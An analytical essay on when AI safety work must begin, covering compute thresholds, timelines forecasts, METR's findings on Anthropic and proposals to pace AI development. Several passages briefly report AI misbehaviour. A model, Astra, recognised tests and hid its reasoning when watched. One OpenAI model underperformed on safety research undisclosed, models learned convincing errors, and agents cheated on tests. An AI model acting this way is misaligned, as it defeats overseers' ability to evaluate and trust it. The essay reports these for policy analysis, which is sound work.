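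Compute is a poor measure of danger, however. In Anthropic's example of steady progress, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, by which point it would fall below both thresholds.

The laws allow for this to some extent. The Commission can designate models below the threshold and change the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and may need further legislation. A company can also argue under *Article 52* that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the EU threshold.

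### How can anyone test a model before it exists?

A rule requiring proof of safety before training cannot be met, because nobody can have that evidence yet. Even Anthropic does not specify in advance exactly which tests will show that a model has passed its thresholds. There are still three ways to act earlier, but each avoids only part of the problem.

A developer can forecast a large model's abilities from smaller models. The developer trains several with increasing amounts of compute, measures an ability in each and extends the trend. Suppose models trained with 10^24 and 10^25 operations pass 20% and 40% of the tests for a dangerous skill. If each tenfold increase in compute adds another 20 percentage points, a model trained with 10^26 operations will pass 60%, but two results are too few to show whether progress will speed up. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its safety buffer.

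Forecasts can still help a company decide what to prepare. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. Companies can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and may pool their forecasts. An estimate that a dangerous model is likely within a year is too vague to show that the next model is safe, but it justifies starting on better security.

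Developers can also test the model during training. They save a copy at intervals, give it enough extra training to follow instructions, and run automated tests. If the results are worrying, they can run fuller tests, tighten security or stop training. The Code lets companies schedule these tests by time, compute, stage of development, or the access that users and the model itself receive.

In the 29-day example, four equally spaced tests would fall about a week apart. Automated tests can finish in that time, but a laboratory trial with human beginners cannot. The saved copy also lacks the finished model's post-training and tools, so it may seem less capable. These tests can give an early warning, but a good result is weak evidence that the final model will be safe.

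The remaining option is to put conditions on the developer instead of the model. Before training, an inspector could check whether the developer protects its weights, logs access to them and has someone with the authority to stop the run. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, whether or not the developer has released the model.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required more of developers whose models cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. The version that the California State Assembly analysed would have made them set up good governance programmes before training began. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

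Good procedures cannot guarantee a safe model, and a company may comply with them only formally. The Assembly's analysis quotes a 2024 open letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who warned that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and did not think special corporate structures were enough to change this. Conditions on developers therefore work better if outsiders can check compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed legislation that would add auditing, evaluators based inside companies and limits on the speed of development.

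### The cost of acting too early

An early gate delays every model, including those that would have been harmless. Let *p* be the chance that a model would cause a catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk the gate removes, *L* the damage and *C* the cost of the gate. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the gate is worthwhile if

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

Suppose a delay costs $100 million and halves the risk of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the lowest level of property damage that SB 53 treats as catastrophic, the delay is worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe without it exceeds 20%. If the catastrophe would cost $200 billion, in line with Amodei's fear of damage in the hundreds of billions, the chance only has to exceed 0.1%. Very small risks can therefore justify a delay, but it is hard to tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.01% before training.

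Rules written early may also prove too rigid, as Anthropic's fixed lists of safeguards did. Burdensome requirements can discourage a company from admitting that a model has reached the threshold that triggers them.

Preparing early has the fewest drawbacks for security, because a company can build most of it without knowing exactly what the next model will do, and the same protections serve many models. A theft also can't be undone, so adding security afterwards doesn't help. These are strong reasons to require good security before a large training run, even when it is uncertain what the model will be able to do.

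Requiring misuse filters to be complete before training or internal use would be impractical. Anthropic's probe, for example, works on a particular model's internal numbers, so the company cannot finish adjusting it until that model exists. Banning all internal use until the filters were complete would also prevent staff from testing them. Developers can prepare rules and example questions during training, then complete the filters before outsiders get access.

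Security Level 3 is a realistic requirement for a large developer, and METR's framework treats it as a minimum. But RAND considers Level 5 out of reach, so a rule requiring it before training would, for now, stop the companies that complied while others kept training.

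## How early must safety research begin?

A company can start improving its security at any time because most of the methods already exist, but long-term measures such as debate still need research. Debate took eight years to get from a first proposal to a training run on a capable model, and no developer has documented using it in production. If other long-term measures take as long, researchers have to start on them years before the models that need them exist. How many years depends on when those models arrive and how much of the early work will still apply to them.

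### The case for starting early

Adding people can't always speed up research, because some steps have to wait for others. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper one storey at a time. Debate developed this way, since nobody could work on obfuscated arguments until someone had noticed them. But Ord was less certain about serial depth than about anything else in his essay, and the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most. The history of debate doesn't prove that the work needed eight years either. A larger field might have moved faster, and part of the delay was probably a wait for models good enough to argue.

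*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that uncertainty about when AI will arrive is another reason to start early. Many people will have had decades to make advanced AI safe if it comes late, but only those who started early will have had the chance if it comes soon. Extra work usually achieves less as a field grows, so a year of work is worth more if AI comes soon and few people have time to contribute.

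Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and one additional researcher-year is worth ten times as much in the smaller field. He compares two scenarios. In S, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In L, it arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of extra work on S relative to L is

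$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total effort it will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early arrival is about three times as valuable, even though they thought early arrival much less likely.

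A second model gives the opposite result. In it, work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase at the deadline. Under this assumption, the early scenario no longer benefits from leaving others less time to contribute. Only past effort matters, and the median estimate was that L had received three times as much as S. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

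Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two models, but he has little confidence in either. The estimates varied so much that they could support almost any conclusion. In the first model, combining the lowest answers gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. He also suspects that people neglect early scenarios because spending 20 years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will almost certainly look foolish afterwards, even if it was a sensible bet.

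*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that developers who plan to start safety research once the danger becomes obvious should not expect such a moment. People often ignore smoke when those around them ignore it. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows at once that it is acceptable to leave, and Yudkowsky expected no similar signal for AI. Even the inventors closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years.

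Recent events only partly support Yudkowsky, because people did get warnings but disagreed about what they meant. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a visible warning, and Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. METR's November report on the pace of progress at Anthropic also changed minds. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ryan Greenblatt says he was seriously wrong to expect a much smaller speed-up in 2026. But Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone needed the report, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration. Other readers still doubt that the report means superintelligence is close.

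Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that engineers usually learn from accidents, but nobody could try again if an AI system took control from humanity. Safety methods would have to work the first time people relied on them against a system capable of taking control, even though all earlier tests would have involved weaker systems.

This argument is strongest if there is a large jump between the last system whose failure people could recover from and the first whose failure they could not. If progress is smoother, as Shah and colleagues assume, developers should see lesser failures first and learn something from them. They would still need time to apply those lessons, and if research starts only after the first serious accident, they would have only until the next one.

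### The case for waiting

Researchers who start early may work on the wrong problem, a difficulty that Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then find that a different risk mattered more. Early work might also prove unnecessary because other researchers would have solved the problem anyway or later tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

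He was more optimistic about building the field. An hour spent recruiting people early could well lead to a hundred hours of work later, and money or political influence can go to whichever problem turns out to matter. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or that attracts serious academics to it. Otherwise he wanted the next decade to go mostly to choosing a direction, training and growth, with more direct research in the decades after. On that schedule, the shift towards direct research would have begun around 2024.

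Amodei similarly argues that proposals to pause AI development in 2023 made little sense at the time, because models could not yet act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying the alignment of those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He says researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

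Amodei runs a company that a pause would have affected, and his argument is about pausing, not about doing research early. Some research on weak systems has proved useful later. For example, the feedback training that began on Atari games was later used to make InstructGPT. Theorists could also work on debate without a capable model. Amodei's point applies better to the study of how models behave, because nobody could have learned in 2017 how hundreds of agents would cooperate to cheat on a test.

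Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason for patience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development and adoption of useful products. They expect the whole process to take decades, as it did with electricity, and to go especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. This would give people time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act now by collecting evidence and making society more resilient, because those steps are useful under many forecasts.

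Their argument is convincing for harms that spread as businesses adopt AI. It is less reassuring about harms that begin inside an AI company, as the Hugging Face attack did, because a company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model works.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, the harm may come before they have prepared for it.

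Rapid progress makes the dilemma worse, because evidence can be out of date by the time researchers publish it. The first edition of the safety report appeared in January 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains that the field had changed so much by October that an update was issued. Over that year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, rose from about 5% to about 25%. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes of human work to over two hours.

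Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests that companies treat safety rules like their products, releasing an early version and improving it as they learn. His main example is if-then commitments. Nuclear regulators can estimate the probability of damage to a reactor core, but AI has no comparable record of accidents, and Karnofsky thinks mature risk management could easily take decades. He thinks it would be unrealistic to stop AI development for that long and dangerous to leave it without rules. He would judge a company mainly by how often it revises its rules and whether it resolves the questions it left open, and less by how rigorous its first version was.

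A company that can revise its rules can also weaken them. Karnofsky later led the rewrite in which Anthropic dropped its main safety promise. But being able to revise its rules also let the company relax a testing schedule that had made its tests less thorough. A company may change a rule because of new evidence or because the rule has become inconvenient, so outsiders need to see the reason for each change.

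### A four-year project with an uncertain deadline

A simple model, with probabilities invented for illustration, shows why the starting date matters. Suppose a safety method takes four years to develop, and the first system that needs it could arrive at any time.

| Years from now | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system has arrived | 10% | 25% | 40% | 52% | 62% | 70% |

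If researchers start now, they finish in four years and have a 52% chance of being too late. If they wait two years to start, they finish in six, and the chance rises to 70%, which includes a one-in-four chance that the system arrives before they begin.

If researchers start at once and something delays the system's arrival by a year, the chance that it arrives before they finish their four years of research falls to 40%, which is the chance that it would have arrived within three years without the delay. Finishing the research in three years instead of four would have the same effect.

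Waiting can still be the better choice if it improves the research enough. Waiting two years lowers the chance of finishing on time from 48% to 30%, so the later project must be at least 1.6 times as likely to produce something useful. Ord's tenfold difference would easily meet this condition, but he wrote when he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. If two years of watching models improve would cut the project from four years to two, waiting would not change the chance of finishing on time.

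The model treats an unfinished project as worthless, although half-finished work on monitoring might still catch some dangerous behaviour. It assumes that the research succeeds, that companies adopt the results immediately, and that there is a single deadline, although a capable system may arrive gradually. It also leaves out that an early start might attract more researchers and shorten the project, or that a failed early project might discourage them.

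### When might such systems arrive?

Real forecasts differ far more than small changes to the table would suggest. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published some of the earliest predicted dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

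Their simpler methods extend recent trends and mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. A more detailed model, which also accounts for AI speeding up further research, gives a median of February 2027 in one version. They wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026 and got much later dates for a broader milestone, the point at which AI outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave only slightly earlier dates than the experts.

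| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026, experts | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it comes this century |
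| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, if it comes this century |

The gap is partly because the panel answered before METR published its findings on Anthropic, which were the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's new dates. Forecasters also disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect such a system to lead quickly to AI that outdoes people at almost everything. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that sceptics dispute this step, arguing that a superhuman AI researcher would still need data from other fields, which could take a long time to collect. METR's report does not address that question.

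Some sceptics also think tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and Naam argues that the real tasks AI can handle are much shorter than the forecasts assume. The length of tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

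Even the same forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly. The AI Futures Project's original scenario, published in April 2025, had AI automating AI research in 2027. At the end of 2025, the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress seemed somewhat slower and gave a date of "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Within months, he had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). After METR's report, Eli Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. These dates are for different milestones, but they show how much a forecast can change within a year.

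Ord concludes in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to determine the date and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He similarly thinks a plan is bad if it cannot be ready by 2027, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

Cotton-Barratt's two scenarios offer one way to plan for both. His early scenario runs to 2035 and includes the AI Futures Project's dates, while the panel's medians fall in his late one. The two kinds of work had broadly similar value in the models, so a field that prepared for only one scenario would probably miss good opportunities. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* reaches the firmer conclusion that donors should probably be spending more now.

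### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but the evaluators' overall judgement was less precise, and they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

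METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster and so did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's best guess, though very uncertain, is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 had been less than 4% before the report.

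The benchmark evidence may have another explanation. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and Ord argues that such runs usually produce a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, he finds a speed-up factor of only about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied more on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Rodriguez thinks Ord's criticism of the scores is fair, but outsiders cannot check whether the redacted evidence answers it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thinks they were right, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

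Tadepalli, an economist, at first largely confirmed METR's findings but later grew more doubtful. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no change in how much AI helps researchers. Tadepalli expects that faster growth in experimental compute contributed about as much as AI assistance.

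Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this means researchers work about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. But GPT-5.2 was already useful, and these figures leave out its contribution because the question only compared newer models with it.

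METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of those limits changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Its judgements can also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key area of research. By October, staff were using much more capable internal models.

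If Tadepalli is right, the AI Futures Project's dates lose much of their support. But the case for starting early doesn't depend entirely on settling this dispute. Even at 1.4 times the old pace, progress expected to take seven years would take five, so a four-year project could be delayed by only one year instead of three.

### Can AI do the safety research?

Some people hope to avoid the deadline by having AI do most of the research. *What's the short timeline plan?*, written by a member of Apollo Research, describes such a plan. An AI company would withhold from the public its first AI capable of replacing a top researcher and use it largely for safety work. In less than a year, that AI would complete research that would take people 100 years, and the company would use the results to make the next model safe.

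Before the plan can begin, developers must secure the model's weights at RAND's Level 4 or higher, or someone could steal the model and ignore any safety work. By then, they must also know that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not secretly working against them, or be able to stop it if it is. The plan also assumes that the company's leaders would use the model for safety rather than to build a stronger one.

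The plan therefore leaves people some research to do in advance, with an earlier deadline. They no longer need to work out by themselves how to control a superintelligence, but they need to know how to make an automated researcher trustworthy by the time one exists. The AI Futures Project forecasts that this could be in 2027, which is too soon for a four-year project to finish if it has not yet started.

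AI already does some of this work well. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have automated the search for jailbreaks, a task that suits AI because it is easy to check whether an attack succeeded. Rodriguez reports that Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work by August, up from almost none early in the year, though people still supervised it. One researcher said staff had found promising directions simply by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked.

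Much of alignment research has no such test, so someone has to judge whether an experiment shows that a model is honest, or whether an argument for its safety has a gap. METR's estimate of the speed-up comes mainly from tasks that are easier to grade. The AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack were too ready to believe the agents they were studying. A model rewarded for safety research that people find convincing might learn to produce convincing errors, as the models in Zhou's and Wang's experiments did. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had performed worse on some safety research without disclosing it.

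Human judgement can therefore limit the gain even when AI is very fast. Suppose AI does half the work of a research project 12 times as fast, while people do the other half at their old pace. The whole project goes only

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast. A four-year project would then take a little over two years, which would help a great deal if dangerous systems arrived on the old schedule.

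But the same AI can speed up the arrival of those systems. Suppose it doubles the pace of both safety research and capabilities progress. The project in the earlier example would finish in two years, but by then capabilities would have advanced as far as they otherwise would in four. The chance of being too late would still be 52%. It would fall only if AI sped up safety research more than capabilities, or if developers gave safety a larger share of the work.

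## Can slowing AI development give safety work enough time?

Companies could give safety research more time by pacing, which means slowing capability gains without stopping development. In the earlier example of a four-year safety project, a two-month delay would lower the chance that the project finishes too late only from 52% to about 50%, while a one-year delay would lower it to 40%. The steps companies have taken so far last weeks, but many supporters of a full pause think safety work needs years.

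### Four ways to slow down

| Measure | What it restricts | What can continue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All work on more capable models, for a set time or until some condition holds | Use of existing models, and safety research | The 2023 open letter |
| Speed limit | How quickly one model can lead to the next | Development at the permitted rate | A compulsory wait before a new model helps build its successor |
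| Capability ceiling | Models above a set level of ability | All work below that level | OpenAI's proposed common limits |
| Release delay | Public access to a finished model | Training and internal use | Anthropic's hold on general release of new frontier models |

A release delay doesn't slow capability gains, because the company keeps improving its models in private. It reduces misuse by outsiders but doesn't prevent a model from sabotaging research inside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that US officials imposed such a delay in 2026, making OpenAI postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split access into restricted tiers.

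Limiting the pace of AI development gives safety researchers a fairly predictable amount of extra time, whether or not they use it well. Capping AI capabilities until the safety work succeeds could give them much longer, but somebody has to decide what counts as success.

### From a pause to the option of slowing down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company agreed.

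Anthropic called for a pause in June 2026, days after it confidentially filed to go public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that sceptics saw the call as a business strategy to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic kept racing toward it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same.

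The employees' letter of July 28, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. It had 1,224 signatures at first, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and later 1,324, according to Willison. Early signatories included roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz points out that people could sign it even if they thought a slowdown would be premature, so the signatures show support for preparing to slow down more than for slowing down.

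The signatories turned to the government because of a collective-action problem in which no company can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic gave the same reason for dropping its main safety promise.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, examine the letter's reasoning. They find good evidence that AI is taking over more research tasks, but weaker evidence about how much this will speed up progress. They support preparing for a slowdown but are not sure its benefits would outweigh its downsides. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous levels of research automation if a slowdown becomes necessary. A company that crossed one would have incentives to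 move resources into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

### Amodei's speed limit

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models, including how the company trains them.
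2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some forms of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Evaluators come first because no company can rely on a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can check it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed pacing, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies delay releases by withholding new capabilities from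 the public.

Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that the evaluators have not had full employee-like access, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings are an example. Evaluators can still learn a great deal under such terms, but the public has to take more of their conclusions on trust.

In November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The law would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that complied could still face lawsuits for harm it caused through carelessness.

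Under the speed limit, a company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could then extend the wait substantially. The wait would give people time to study the model before it influenced its successor.

The wait matters most if AI research accelerates. Suppose each model speeds up work on the next, so that four generations take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months to build, or 11.25 months in total. A three-month wait after each of the first three would raise the total to 20.25 months and keep successive generations at least three months apart. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait.

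In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that starting the rule in January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland calls the estimate's assumptions generous because they apply the wait to every small improvement in a model. A law that covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities" might let a company make many smaller improvements without waiting.

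Lifland would make the wait longer and also favours a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. He prefers this to Amodei's idea of blocking models that pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Given the state of risk assessment, he expects decisions to block particular models to involve contested judgements, though he would still rather the government made those judgements than the companies.

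### OpenAI's capability ceiling

In its statement on superintelligence, OpenAI proposes limiting how far AI's capabilities may exceed people's, instead of how fast AI is developed. The limits would evolve over time and apply even to perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Developers would have to stop at each limit until they showed that their safeguards were sufficient. For the first limit, OpenAI would mainly ask whether people can monitor the model.

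Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers give the model text that it has not seen in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}$$

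A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki's figures come from tests on OpenAI's own code. OpenAI published them despite their value to competitors.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
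| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | A later OpenAI model | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | Future models | Unknown, but he expects further transformative abilities |

Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.69, and a loss of 0.76 to 2.14. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki argues that such modest changes in prediction have brought large and surprising changes in ability. He thinks AI could make a similar series of breakthroughs in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

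He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on the monitoring milestone that would let them pass it, but he specifies neither the perplexity at which they should stop nor the test that a new monitor would have to pass. He also lists four weaknesses of the measure:

- Companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't measure any task that people care about directly.
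- It misses progress outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest achievable score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability.

Perplexity's most serious weakness as the basis for a capability ceiling is that it misses progress made outside pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based only on perplexity would therefore have missed most of the company's progress in that period. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity, but developers would have to agree on those as well.

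Comparing companies is easier. Their models divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.8 with tokens averaging four bytes, and another has 0.9 with tokens averaging five. Dividing each score by ln 2 and by the token length gives 0.29 and 0.26 bits per byte, so the second model predicts the same text better even though its log-perplexity is higher. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, therefore suggests comparing bits per byte. Microsoft could already report a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models because it used OpenAI's test data and method of dividing text.

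For a shared limit, perplexity has an advantage over compute, because more efficient algorithms would not let an equally capable model slip past it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that the company stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that Astra recognised about half of its tests as tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, but the company released it anyway. The pause gave OpenAI enough time to tighten security, but not to establish whether the model was aligned.

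Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had fixed over 18,000 security flaws and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

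Anthropic is also trying out a shorter version of Amodei's proposed wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research.

The AI Futures Project used its computer model of AI progress to estimate how much these measures would delay particular milestones. The table gives medians because the results vary widely between simulated futures.

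| Measure | Median postponement |
|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | Automated AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| Legal wait of 60–90 days | Automated AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5–5 months |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because it holds back one training run while other research continues, and the later run will benefit from any better methods researchers find in those weeks. The 14-day wait is shorter but applies again to each new model. Lifland thinks the modeled effect of the pretraining delay is slightly too small, but even a week's delay would barely change the odds for a four-year safety project.

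This estimate covers only the delay in dangerous capabilities. The delay could still be worthwhile for security, because better protection would be in place before the new weights existed, but it gains very little time for alignment research.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that Anthropic changed its plans. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic kept putting new models on sale. But the share prospectus Anthropic filed in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to post-training anyway. Embedded evaluators could answer that question if Anthropic let them see and publish its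 training plans.

### Would China catch up?

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published estimates of how much the US can slow down. It estimates that Chinese models are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow the American lead.

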